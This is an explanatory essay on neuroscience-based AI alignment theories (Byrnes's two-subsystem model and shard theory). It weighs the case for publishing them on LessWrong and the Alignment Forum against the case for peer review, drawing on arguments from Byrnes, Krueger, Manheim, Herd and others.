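# Forum publication versus peer review for neuroscience-based alignment theories

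## The theories and the places where they were published

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. The problem arises because a modern AI system gets whatever goals it has from a learning process that engineers set up, not from code in which they specify those goals directly. Much alignment research is therefore about how different kinds of training lead to different kinds of motivation.

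Some alignment researchers draw on neuroscience. Steven Byrnes does so because he thinks developers may one day build AI on the brain's principles, in which case neuroscience can help us predict what such a system would want. Alex Turner argues that humans are the only general intelligence known to develop human-compatible values, so anyone who wants to produce such values on purpose should study how they arise in people.

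Byrnes's work on "brain-like AGI safety" and the shard theory of Turner and Quintin Pope are the best-known neuroscience-based alignment theories. Both rest on claims that a neuroscientist could check. Both appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, rather than in a journal.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes is a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, a nonprofit research organisation. He studies artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything human minds can do, including founding a company and running it for years without help. He thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which it learns a predictive model of the world, considers possible plans, and favours the ones whose predicted results score well. The reward function is the rule underlying those scores. Large language models, the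 technology behind today's chatbots, work differently enough that he treats them as outside his topic.

The theory starts from a division of the brain that Byrnes describes in the third post of his series, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. He argues that more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, "learns from scratch". He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. Its learning rules and broad wiring are innate, but its adjustable connections start at random values, so its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and become useful only as experience and training signals shape those connections.

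The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome specifies its circuits directly. Byrnes compares them to the "business logic" in commercial software, the long lists of rules for specific situations. When the body is short of food, for example, a circuit produces the feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility. Some circuits act without the cortex. Mice seem to have a brainstem detector for an expanding dark shape overhead, which usually means a bird, and it is wired directly to a circuit for running away.

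The name "steering" refers to the signals that these innate circuits send to the learning part. Byrnes argues that a squirrel's cortex and a human's cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts and the human learns to seek social standing because their brainstems reward different things. Similarly, the same machine learning algorithm will learn chess or Go, depending on the reward and the data the programmer supplies.

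The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to anything the cortex has learned. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn a pattern that stands for "expanding dark shape", but which neurons store it depends on the animal's experience, so the genome cannot specify a wire from those neurons to the escape circuit. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure whose layout the genome can fix in advance. Innate circuits also cannot pick out debt, popularity or soy sauce, so they cannot reward or punish these things directly.

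In later posts, the first of which he labelled a sketch, Byrnes proposes roughly the following explanation of how a person could come to care about a friend.

1. The brainstem contains crude innate detectors for human faces and voices, and it turns a baby's attention towards them.
2. The cortex, learning from scratch, builds a detailed model of particular people, the friend among them, and of what people feel. The innate circuits cannot read this model.
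3. The brain also contains predictors that learn. Each time the innate detector fires, a predictor adjusts itself to respond to the cortical activity that came just before. After enough repetitions the mere thought of the friend sets the predictor off, and the Steering Subsystem receives a "person" signal with nobody in sight.
4. Other predictors learn in the same way to signal feelings such as pleasure or pain. The cortex represents a friend's pleasure partly with the patterns it uses for one's own, so the thought of a happy friend briefly sets off the signal for pleasure.
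5. An innate circuit issues reward when the "person" and "pleasure" signals arrive together and the relationship is friendly. From then on, plans that would please the friend feel worth carrying out, much as plans to get dinner do.

The genome does not need to contain the concept of a friend at any step in this chain. It only has to specify some detectors, some training signals and a rule for combining them. The evidence for the steps is uneven. Studies of newborns support the first step. For the last, Byrnes can point to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, sociability and aggression, and he expects to find the same in humans. The specific rule that turns a friend's happiness into reward is his conjecture.

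The alignment problem arises because programmers, not evolution, would write the reward function of a brain-like AGI, and they could write almost anything. Byrnes asks which innate drives such a system would need to be intelligent. Curiosity is probably one, at least early in training, when the system knows nothing and would otherwise have little reason to explore. Social instincts, which give rise to guilt, altruism and the sense of fairness, are probably unnecessary. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths understand the world well but seem to lack some of these instincts. A developer could just as easily add a drive that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance.

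Byrnes therefore expects developers, by default, to build systems that are capable and curious but indifferent to human welfare. Changing that would require working out how social instincts operate and persuading developers to include them. An obvious alternative would be a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to implement it. The two-subsystem picture suggests one reason, which is that "what my supervisor wants" is the sort of learned concept that a prewritten reward rule cannot easily pick out. The series centres on the open problem of what to write in the reward function, for which Byrnes offers research directions but no solution.

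A reader can accept the neuroscience and reject the safety conclusion. Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who develops theories of the cortex, has a similar two-part picture of the brain but does not regard catastrophic accidents with AGI as a risk. Byrnes does not claim to have invented the two-part picture, and it is not settled science. He says many computational modellers would accept that the cortex learns from scratch, while most evolutionary psychologists would not.

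### Shard theory

Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University when he and Turner developed shard theory. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Their main essay is about what values are and how they form in a brain. According to the summary in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, they hold that values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", built up by reward. They call these influences shards.

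They begin by assuming, much as Byrnes does, that most of the cortex starts out random and that the brain learns both by predicting its inputs and by reinforcement. When a reward arrives, the brain strengthens the computations that led to it, a process researchers call credit assignment.

Their running example is a baby with a pouch of juice. Suppose the genome specifies a circuit that gives reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to pick up the pouch and sip, and the reward strengthens whatever produced that movement. At first, the baby learns little more than a reflex to reach for a juice pouch in the middle of her visual field. She cannot yet plan, and juice behind her back doesn't affect what she does.

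Later she has a basic world model, which includes the fact that there is juice behind her. One day she turns round and sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex. Because turning round came before the reward, credit assignment strengthens that action too, specifically in situations where she believes the juice is behind her. After many such episodes, the reflex has grown into something that draws on her beliefs about the world, which Pope and Turner call a juice-shard. It becomes active in situations like those in which it formed, and then "bids" for plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice. Other shards bid for other plans, and her behaviour results from this competition.

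CHAI also uses the example of a friend. In its version, a friend's smile triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this creates a friendship-shard, which makes the person more inclined to spend time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby. This version gives much less explanation than Byrnes's of why a smile is rewarding, and more of what happens afterwards.

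The theory implies that reward and what a person wants are different. The baby ends up wanting juice, not the firing of her sugar circuit, even though that circuit shaped her. Pope and Turner think this view makes sense of a range of human biases and inconsistencies, since there is no reason to expect influences that formed in separate contexts to add up to one coherent goal.

Shard theory is also meant to cover machines. *Shard Theory*, an overview from a training programme for alignment researchers, defines it as a research programme about how the reinforcement schedules of learning agents relate to the values those agents acquire. If the research succeeds, a developer could choose rewards and their order to instil the values they want.

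Turner said that shard theory "inherits an enormous amount" from Byrnes's picture of the brain and from private exchanges with him in the spring of 2022. He also said that he knew of no point of neuroscience on which they disagreed, and that Byrnes knew far more neuroscience than he did. Their clearest shared premise is that the genome cannot directly access learned concepts. Pope and Turner argue, for instance, that it cannot directly wire in a fear of death as an abstract idea, because nothing fixes in advance where in the brain that idea will form. An evolutionary psychologist soon disputed this argument.

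Turner said the differences were in emphasis and scope. Shard theory focuses on how shards bargain with one another, where biases come from, and moral reflection as a kind of deliberation among shards. He also expected it to apply to AI systems more generally. He disagreed with the view that shards are little people in the head, estimating that most are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

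The two theories are therefore not independent. If the cortex does not learn from scratch, both are undermined, and their agreement that it does adds little evidence for the claim.

Byrnes published the 15 posts of his series between January and May 2022. Together they are about as long as a 300-page book. The shard theory essays followed later that year, and the main one was out by 14 October, when CHAI posted its summary. Byrnes has kept revising his series, and in January 2026 he went through all of it and published a new version. He recently expanded his account of who accepts and who rejects learning from scratch, and added "reward function design" to the list of research programmes he would like other people to take up.

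### How the forums work

LessWrong began in 2009 as a community blog around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on human rationality. Yudkowsky also co-founded an AI safety research institute, and AI has been a major topic on the site from early on. Opening an account takes less than 30 seconds, according to the site's FAQ, and members may post on almost any subject.

LessWrong's moderators, however, read every new member's first post and first comment before it goes live, as the site's guide for new users explains, and they apply particularly high standards to newcomers who write about AI. They look for clear writing, sound reasoning and some awareness of what the site has already discussed. Rejected submissions go on a public page without the writer's username, so that others can check the decision. Established members' posts go live at once, and moderators decide afterwards which ones belong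 on the front page.

Readers then vote. An upvote means "I want to see more of this", and a downvote means the reverse. The total, called karma, helps determine how long a post stays prominent. Members whose own writing has earned more karma have stronger votes, regardless of their knowledge of neuroscience, and anyone can cast an extra-strong vote when they feel strongly. Readers can register agreement separately from approval on comments, but not on posts. A post's karma thus measures how much the site's regular members value it, not whether they think its claims are true.

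Readers post detailed criticism in public comments under the post, and the author can reply within minutes or years later. No one is assigned to read a post or required to comment on it. Authors can revise their posts at any time, and Byrnes lists his changes at the foot of his. Authors with enough karma (50 for posts on their personal blog, 2,000 for front-page posts) can also delete comments under their own posts and ban particular users from commenting there. Moderators feature about three posts a week and send them to a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

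The Alignment Forum is narrower. The team that runs LessWrong announced a test version in July 2018 and launched the site that October, according to the EA Forum, a sister discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The Alignment Forum shares a database with LessWrong, and everything on it automatically appears on LessWrong, where any member can comment.

The Alignment Forum is distinctive in limiting who can post. It had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to the FAQ that contains its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* section. Members can publish without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment for a living is not enough to get in, and the administrators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members have become excited about a person's work. Everyone else can post on LessWrong and hope for promotion,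 or submit to the forum directly. Direct submitters get a decision within three days, according to the forum's *AF Non Member Submission Success* notice, and their posts are public on LessWrong in the meantime. A rejected post does not get the forum's endorsement, but people can still read it on LessWrong.

### Journals, conferences and preprint servers

Journals review papers before publishing them. The author sends a manuscript to an editor, who may reject it without sending it to referees, as often happens at selective journals. Otherwise, the editor invites experts on the subject to act as referees, usually two or three. Many decline. Those who accept write reports on whether the evidence supports the claims, what the author has overlooked and how much is new, and they recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Referees normally know who the author is but remain anonymous to the author.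 The editor makes the decision, usually after at least one round of revision. The process commonly takes several months and sometimes more than a year.

Most journals keep referees' reports private, but a growing number publish them. Since 2023, the biology journal eLife has published every paper it sends out for review, with the referees' assessment attached, instead of accepting or rejecting papers after review.

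Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, most prominently NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each receives thousands of papers by a fixed deadline, and software helps match them to referees by comparing each submission with the referees' own writing. Many referees have also submitted papers in the same round. Typically three or more referees score each paper without knowing who wrote it, and the authors then have a short period to reply. After that, a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reports and recommends a decision to the programme chairs. The process takes around four months. The conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions, and rejected authors can revise and try the next conference. ICLR posts its reviews publicly online.

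Matching referees to a paper matters when its theory spans two fields. Reviewing Byrnes's argument takes expertise in both the hypothalamus and reinforcement learning. A neuroscience journal's editor would tend to find referees with the first kind of expertise, and a machine-learning conference would tend to find referees with the second.

A preprint server gives a paper a permanent public record, usually within days, without waiting for peer review, which may never happen. On arXiv, the main server for physics and computer science, volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but not whether the results are right. A new author generally needs an endorsement from an established one. Byrnes has put his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* on a preprint server.

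These checks are light, but they can still keep a paper out. Since late 2025, the computer science section of arXiv has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, stopped taking new submissions about AI for about three months from November 2025, as its director Cohen (2026) reports. It turned away papers on AI models and on theories about the future of AI, but made exceptions for some empirical studies of AI in society. The moderators needed relief from the volume and time to write a policy, and they wanted authors to find other ways to distribute such papers.

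## The case for publishing on forums

In a 2018 launch statement reproduced on the EA Forum, the founders of the Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or conference. They built a forum instead because the internet allowed it to offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

The forum's founders designed it for a young field, in which alignment researchers worked at many organisations, took very different approaches and had no agreed methods. They wanted one place where these researchers could talk and where newcomers could follow the discussion and join in. Their rule of thumb was that anything a researcher would mention to a colleague in the lab would make a suitable post.

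Thirty-four of the people invited to the test version answered a question about how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. On a five-point scale, new theoretical work scored 4.4 and new machine-learning work 4.2. Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions, which journals seldom print, scored 4.1.

The Alignment Forum's current FAQ gives similar reasons for publishing on forums: immediate publication, easy sharing through links, and ratings by many readers, which the administrators describe as a kind of peer review.

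The claim about speed is hard to dispute. The "more comprehensive" claim was a forecast, and the founders' own survey gave it only modest support. Together, the 34 respondents expected to write about one post and three comments a day, or roughly three comments per post. A comment can be a single line, whereas a journal's referees each assess the whole paper.

Who comments also matters for a theory about the brain. The forum's first members came from alignment groups such as those at DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI, and the founders planned to let a moderator from each group invite others. Full-time researchers in neighbouring fields could apply, but a post about the hypothalamus would still mostly reach people whose expertise was in AI. The field may also get a journal, as *An Alignment Journal* describes plans for one that would pay its referees.

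### A neuroscientist's comparison

In March 2023 David Krueger, a machine-learning academic, urged alignment researchers outside universities to write up their work for machine-learning venues. One of those who disagreed, almost certainly Seth Herd, had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong. Herd spent about 23 years studying human thought with neural network models of the brain and left that work at the end of 2022.

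Herd considered LessWrong's way of publishing far better overall than a journal's. He said that waiting for referees slows the exchange of ideas enormously. Experts also tend to discuss journal articles in private, so other readers never learn what they thought, whereas the discussion of a post appears publicly below it. He thought forums could still be rigorous, because labels could separate long, careful work from quick notes. He recalled a proposal for much the same system in neuroscience around 2003, and blamed the field's culture for its failure to catch on.

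The following year he added that scientists have little incentive to criticise a prominent theory in a journal, because doing so annoys everyone attached to the theory and brings little in return unless the paper is outstanding. On the Alignment Forum, a good criticism earns karma that everyone can see, so people have a reason to write one. But Herd argued that karma works as a record of scientific value only in a closed community of experts, so he recommended the Alignment Forum's model rather than LessWrong's.

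Brain-based theories do not meet that condition very well. Alignment Forum members are experts on alignment, but few of them could say whether the amygdala learns from scratch. There is also some evidence that karma is a poor reward for careful work. Byrnes once spent about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status. When he compared them with three posts that had taken him a few hours each, the first two had 71 and 36 karma and the other three had 57, 60 and 121. He said this was the usual pattern, because long projects produce boring technical detail and quick posts are more fun to read. He also thought that a comprehensive literature review, which referees like, tends to lower a post's karma. This does not bother him, as he advises authors to ignore karma, but it is a problem for anyone who wants votes to replace referees.

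Herd has first-hand experience of both systems, which gives his comparison some weight. But he is not a neutral judge, because he decided early in his academic career not to chase publications and is now a research fellow at Astera, where Byrnes also works.

### What writing for review would cost

Byrnes disagreed with Krueger too. He had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. He had no immediate plans to write one and said the decision was clear-cut.

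Byrnes wrote that researchers can spend their time working things out, explaining the results to people who already worry about AI risk, or explaining them to the wider machine-learning community. He thought all three were worth doing, but believed that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would cut the amount of the first two by half or more. The loss would be greatest where the prospect of review affected what a researcher chose to study.

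He compared alignment researchers to climate modellers. The public needs to hear about climate models, but we still want modellers to spend most of their time improving the models, in technical language, with other modellers. The comparison supports specialist work, but it doesn't show that specialists can do without peer review, because climate modellers publish in journals where other modellers referee their papers.

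Byrnes also objected to Krueger's suggestion that funders should require formal publications. He argued that jobs, grants and status already depend on visible signs of progress, which researchers can produce without making much actual progress. Requiring papers would strengthen an incentive that was already too strong.

In a 2024 post, which he labelled a "not-terribly-informed rant", he explained how this incentive changes which subjects people choose. Most of his evidence came from his years in physics. As a graduate student he wrote a careful derivation of how light behaves in stacks of thin films, along with free software, because the explanations he could find had typos and the programs had bugs. He thinks this probably did far more for solar-cell research than his official projects on the subject. But the physics was old, so he treated it as a hobby and left it out of his dissertation.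 Meanwhile, he co-authored two papers that connected solar cells with multiferroics, a fashionable class of materials. In his view, the effect was neither especially strong nor promising for practical use, yet the papers were later cited 600 and 1,700 times.

Sometimes he would also work through an old controversy in the literature and conclude that one side had been right about everything. No journal would publish that conclusion, so he could do nothing with it as an academic, but it would have made a good blog post.

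In his alignment work, much of the two-subsystem theory consists of selecting and connecting existing findings, so referees who wanted novelty might reject it even if it was correct and useful. However, neuroscience journals publish reviews and purely theoretical papers, so his experience in experimental physics may make the obstacle look bigger than it is.

One of Byrnes's examples was partly wrong. He had described a 22-page paper by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and colleagues as a nice little blog post that academic conventions had inflated. Shah replied that a blog post for the same audience would have been about as long. He said the appendices contained proofs that readers would otherwise have had to take on trust, and that writing real code for the examples had improved them. Byrnes added a correction. Byrnes had also complained that the referees mostly faulted the paper for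 not being surprising or new enough, and Shah remembered being annoyed by the reviews for similar reasons.

The halving of research output is Byrnes's guess. Nobody has measured it, and the true figure must vary a great deal. A researcher who has just finished a self-contained experiment might lose a few weeks to writing it up. A loss of half seems plausible for work like Byrnes's, because he would have had to cut a book-length theory into separate articles, find a suitable journal for each, and write a literature review for each.

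Whether peer review is worth these drawbacks depends on how much referees help. Another alignment researcher, who had published several physics papers, said the only useful thing a referee had ever done was find a typo in an equation. That may just be one person's bad luck, but most of the evidence people offer on either side is also anecdotal.

### Who reads a blog post

Byrnes argued that academics do read blog posts. Machine-learning researchers often publish a post alongside a paper because more people can follow the post. He also argued that anyone able to write a machine-learning paper could write a post in the same vocabulary in a fraction of the time, with a comparable chance of reaching machine-learning researchers, since many conference papers find few readers.

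He gave no readership figures for either format. His example of companion posts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because those posts accompany a paper, and some people presumably read them for that reason. Forum posts can also be read without being cited. Byrnes reports in his annual review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), that several people wanted to cite his introductory series but were unable or unwilling to put Alignment Forum posts in a bibliography. This was one of his reasons for putting the series on a preprint server.

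Byrnes also expected good ideas to reach machine-learning researchers through people in computer science departments who worry about AI risk, such as Krueger and the staff of CHAI. This could help shard theory, since Turner was at CHAI when he developed it. Byrnes mentioned no comparable group in neuroscience departments, and he said he had nothing suitable for a machine-learning conference. The academics he most needed to reach were neuroscientists, and he approached them directly.

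He writes some of his posts for neuroscientists, addressing the assumptions they are likely to hold and avoiding jargon from other fields. When a post discusses a particular scientist's work, he sometimes cold-emails that scientist to ask for comments before he publishes. He also emails authors with questions about their papers, hoping to start a conversation. He considers the work of a handful of neuroscientists unusually relevant to AGI and is always looking for reasons to contact them.

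By 2023 he was "pretty confident" that this had worked. He believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas in detail than was typical for someone two years into the field and working on it barely half-time, and far more than if he had put the same hours into peer-reviewed papers. As evidence that papers go unread, he said that authors sometimes told him he might be the first person, apart from their collaborators and the referees, to have read their paper closely.

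This is one author's impression of his own influence. Byrnes gave no count, and someone who sends a lot of emails hears mainly from the people who reply. His comparison with papers he never wrote can't be checked. The anecdote is believable, but even the neglected papers had referees, so at least two or three people with relevant expertise had probably read each one carefully, while a forum post may not get such readers.

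Byrnes's success, if he is right about it, may also be due more to his emails than to the forum. Someone publishing in a journal can send the same emails. One entrant in an alignment writing contest emailed friends to ask for comments on a draft, and more than 70% of them responded with comments. After the entry won $2,000, the entrant asked for feedback publicly and had received three short comments by the time of writing. Friends are more obliging than strangers, so the comparison isn't a fair test, but it suggests that people give feedback mostly when someone asks them personally. Publishing on the forum gives Byrnes time to write the emails and lets him change a post as soon as he gets an answer.

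Byrnes also gets help from his coworker Herd, a former neuroscientist. In 2025 Herd found a critical mistake in an early draft of two posts on human social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote both. Journals hope for this kind of correction from referees, and Byrnes got it before publication without a journal. But he happened to have a coworker with relevant expertise, which other forum authors may not have.

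His ideas have spread somewhat beyond the forums. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, bases its argument about alignment on his two-part picture of the brain.

### From a blog post to an AI system

Byrnes's long-term goal is to influence people who have not yet started the work that worries him. In *My AGI safety research*, he explains how a blog post might eventually affect the design of an AGI.

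Byrnes imagines researchers who are inventing a brain-like form of reinforcement learning. They have to fill a slot in their source code labelled "reward function". At first they try obvious rewards to see what impressive results they can get. When the system misbehaves, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work while the system is weak and to fail dangerously once it becomes highly capable. If the developers notice the problem in time, they may search the literature for a reward function that would be safe at that level of capability. He wants them to find clear explanations and workable ideas there.

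If Byrnes's ideas will have their effect this way, approval from today's referees matters less than whether a worried engineer can find and understand the material years from now. Posts can help because they are free to read, and Byrnes can keep correcting them and explain an idea at whatever length it needs.

Each step in the story is a prediction, however, and only part of it depends on where Byrnes publishes. Developers might never build AGI of this kind, or might notice the danger too late. A developer who looked for answers by following references from paper to paper could miss the forum posts, for the same reason that people asked Byrnes for something they could cite. The posts would also have to contain something useful. At the end of 2025 Byrnes had two general plans for aligning a brain-like AGI and thought that both had severe problems, which might have no solution. For now the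 story gives him a reason to spend his time on research instead of writing for review, but it gives less support to the view that a forum is the best place to leave the results.

### Authors without Byrnes's advantages

David Manheim, who writes regularly for both peer-reviewed outlets and forums, accepted that Byrnes's approach was fine for Byrnes, but called him "very unusually proactive". Manheim thought the typical member of the community would be far better off engaging with outside experts as Byrnes did, but that doing so without peer-reviewed work was rare and in many ways harder than publishing a paper. He added that early-career researchers struggle to be taken seriously without a record that outsiders can recognise. Byrnes had a PhD, unlike many others in the community.

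Manheim's point is persuasive, though he had no figures either. Byrnes's doctorate shows a busy neuroscientist that the stranger asking for comments has done scientific research before, even though a physics degree isn't evidence that he knows about the hypothalamus. A student with no degree or papers can offer only a link to a forum post, and is probably less likely to get an answer.

Funding also affects who can publish mainly on forums. Astera has funded Byrnes since August 2022, while he has published his work mainly as blog posts. Most young researchers need to apply for jobs and grants, and assessors usually look for papers. Young researchers who skip peer review save time, but they may then be unable to continue their research.

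Turner and Pope were both at a career stage when academics normally need publications. They also had less direct access to expertise on the brain, since they took much of their neuroscience from Byrnes, who taught himself the subject after leaving physics. Byrnes's defence of forum publishing relies heavily on his contact with neuroscientists, so it is weaker for an author who gets that contact second-hand.

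## The case for peer review

A journal's editor finds expert criticism for a paper, while a forum author has to attract it or ask for it. Supporters of peer review think that alignment researchers lose a lot without this help, and that people outside the field lose even more.

Some supporters of peer review work on AI risk themselves. In *Against EA Community Received Wisdom*, a technical safety researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% argues that the effective altruism community is wrong about some basic practical questions, including how much peer review helps people find the truth together.

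### Krueger's argument

Krueger's post condensed several conversations into one stylised exchange. He urged alignment researchers to write for machine-learning venues, and they replied that this took a lot of effort for little gain, since they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Krueger said they were forgetting the people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise, and that machine-learning researchers were taking AI risk more seriously as the technology improved. When the researchers said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, he suggested that they learn or hire someone who did. They finally admitted that they were busy and that nobody wanted to do it, and from this he concluded that funders should insist on work outsiders can use.

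His argument depends on how academics choose what to read. They mostly follow journals, conferences and reference lists, and they decide quickly whether something deserves their time. A post written in a small community's vocabulary, with little about how it relates to earlier research, may take an outsider hours to understand. Most outsiders won't try, so they miss the work even though it is free to read.

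*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), for example, reviews the peer-reviewed literature on AI safety and leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it acknowledges that some communities treat these sites as central and that a truly comprehensive analysis would include them. It also leaves out preprints, so Byrnes's decision to put his series on a preprint server would not have got it into the review.

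Krueger's other argument, which he called cynical, was that researchers who don't publish create a "moat" around their subject. Anyone who wants to work on it has to come and talk to them, and they needn't worry that someone more skilled will discredit their work or make it obsolete. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, but he thought people should consider incentives as well as conscious reasons.

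Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas many journals charge for access. Another said that academic credit goes to whoever publishes, so posting an idea only on LessWrong makes it easier for others to take and is a poor way to protect a claim to it. This commenter thought the burden of formatting and review better explained why researchers choose forums. Either that burden outweighs the benefits, or researchers exaggerate it because the process is boring and frustrating.

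The burden of academic publishing is a more convincing explanation for why researchers stay out of academic venues than a wish to avoid competition. Byrnes, for example, doesn't seem to be avoiding critics, since he emails his work to the neuroscientists best able to find fault with it. But Krueger replied that he was describing an effect, not an intention. Researchers who stay out of academic venues face less competition whatever their reasons, and more competition would push them to write more clearly. His critic eventually agreed that more LessWrong authors should publish, because the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and there was no time left to wait.

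### Publication as a public good

Byrnes had objected that Krueger seemed to think almost everyone was erring in the same direction. Manheim replied that they were. He argued that publication is a public good because most of its benefits go to people other than the author, so authors who weigh the time and effort a paper takes against only their own benefit will publish too little.

Suppose, for example, that preparing a paper for review takes an author 30 working days and brings the author benefits worth 10 days. The author will sensibly decline. But if the paper would also save 20 other researchers two days each, the total benefit is 50 days for 30 days of work, so the author's decision leaves the field worse off.

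This is a good reply to people who skip peer review because they are busy or find it tedious, as Krueger's contacts did, but a weaker one to Byrnes. He was already considering what the field would lose if he and others got less research done, and that research is a public good too. Whether a paper is worth writing then depends on how much research it displaces and how many people it helps, and neither Byrnes nor Manheim had numbers for this.

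Manheim also doubted that the research was always as good as its authors believed. He wrote that it is easy to tell yourself you are making real progress when referees would have "quickly demolished" the work as incomplete or as a repeat of something you had never heard of. He said that his own thinking has to be clearer when he writes for review. He also thought that many forum posts were substandard, and that turning a post into a paper would take much less work if authors aimed for more clarity from the start.

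He accepted that peer review imposes heavy burdens unrelated to quality, and that restating known results can be useful. But he worried that researchers who had never published anything couldn't judge the trade-off well, because they had experienced only one side of it, and that they might never learn the skills they would need to move to academic venues later. He thought they should go through peer review at least once.

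Peer review may also make authors more careful before they submit. A researcher who depends on social media for readers has a reason to overstate claims in a paper's abstract, because exaggerated claims spread. An anonymous referee is likely to challenge such claims, which encourages authors to tone them down first.

Manheim did not estimate how much forum work would fail peer review, and he presumably notices weak posts more easily than weak papers that referees let through.

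### Complaints from outsiders

Other people in the discussion had come to LessWrong from elsewhere and thought its writers were neglecting existing research. One self-described "huge sympathizer" was frustrated that the community talked mainly to itself, and asked its members to stop spending time on things others had already worked out.

Another commenter, who had been posting on the site for about a year, complained of "breath-taking ignorance of existing work in relevant fields". The example was a series of posts on "semiotic physics", which the commenter took to be an application of the mathematics of complex systems to language models. The commenter thought the subject was extremely important but said the participants wrote as if nobody had ever had the idea before. The commenter also admitted being unable to follow the mathematics, which makes it harder to know how much the posts repeated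 earlier work.

A third outsider hated academic publishing for its fees, delays and referees who demand citations of their own papers, among other things. This person still wanted alignment researchers to publish, partly because of how people working in machine learning had reacted to LessWrong articles the outsider had shown them. Some said they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others said the article had too little code or mathematics for them to judge whether it was even wrong. The outsider thought scientists could often tell a forum author very quickly that an idea was impractical, or that scientists already discussed a concern under another name.

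A fourth commenter, who had moved from academia to mainstream machine-learning research, often found LessWrong posts harder to understand than papers. This counts against Byrnes's argument that posts reach such readers more easily. However, Byrnes writes unusually clearly, so his experience may not tell us much about the average post.

Researchers in natural language processing, who study how machines handle text, have similar complaints about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations take place inside a neural network. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they say the newcomers don't engage properly with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods.

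This evidence is anecdotal, and people who are happy with the forums have less reason to complain. But the complaints come from several fields and describe much the same problem. Referees are useful here because, unlike many forum readers, they have read different things from the author.

### Who checks the less popular posts

MacKinlay and Riedel, who are setting up a journal for alignment research, describe peer review in *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* (2026) as a way to use scarce expert time to sort new ideas, so that other researchers know which ones deserve attention. They think the field gets too little peer review because reviewers have poor incentives. Forums and preprint servers avoid the delays of journals, but they generally give up quality certification and institutional legitimacy to do so. Trends and hype can also draw readers' attention away from work that needs checking.

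In a later post about its features and policies, the Alignment Journal adds that work can spread extremely fast online, but feedback is "extremely uneven". A few papers attract deep scrutiny, while all but the most popular work often goes without deep expert review. One reason is that universities regard forum comments as informal, so experts usually get no professional reward for writing them.

Herd argued that forum karma gives critics a reason to write. That may be true for critics who want standing among alignment researchers, but karma is of little use to a neuroscientist applying for a university job.

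The unevenness is a problem because a post's popularity is a poor guide to how much it needs expert review. Long, technical posts have more claims for a specialist to check, but fewer people want to read them, as the low karma of Byrnes's posts on social status suggests. In peer review, an editor can send a manuscript to a specialist even if few people would choose to read it.

The organisers of the Alignment Journal have an obvious interest in saying that the field needs a journal, and they give no figures for how often posts receive expert comments. Still, they publish their plans on LessWrong and are just as critical of the alternatives. They call traditional journals slow, expensive and conservative, and say that machine-learning conferences rely on rushed and poorly motivated reviewers. Byrnes's introductory series and the main shard theory essays are well known on the forums, so they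 may be exceptions to the organisers' claim that few posts attract close scrutiny. The claim is more worrying for the many supporting posts on particular brain circuits.

### A community that judges its own work

Even attentive readers may miss an error if they share the author's assumptions. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues studied how people who work on AI safety produce and spread knowledge. They contend that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

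A study of the AI safety community examined four of its activities: community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. It found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. It gives the example of a hypothetical computer science student whose education, job and reading all come to depend on one community. The student joins a reading group, discovers the forums, chooses a career in AI because of discussions there, and then reads safety research on the same forums in the evenings.

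Ahmed and colleagues' account gives a reason to want some reviewers from outside the community. People who entered a field because they found its central worry convincing may be slow to question an argument that supports that worry. The account does not show that the community's claims are false, and Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to test brain-based theories.

The paper had a disappointing reception on LessWrong, where nobody discussed whether it was right. A link post with the abstract and introduction drew three comments. The first said the text was hard to read and its main point unclear, the second was an apology from the person who had posted it, and the third suggested changing the formatting on the site. One neglected link is weak evidence about a whole community, but a referee would at least have had to address the argument.

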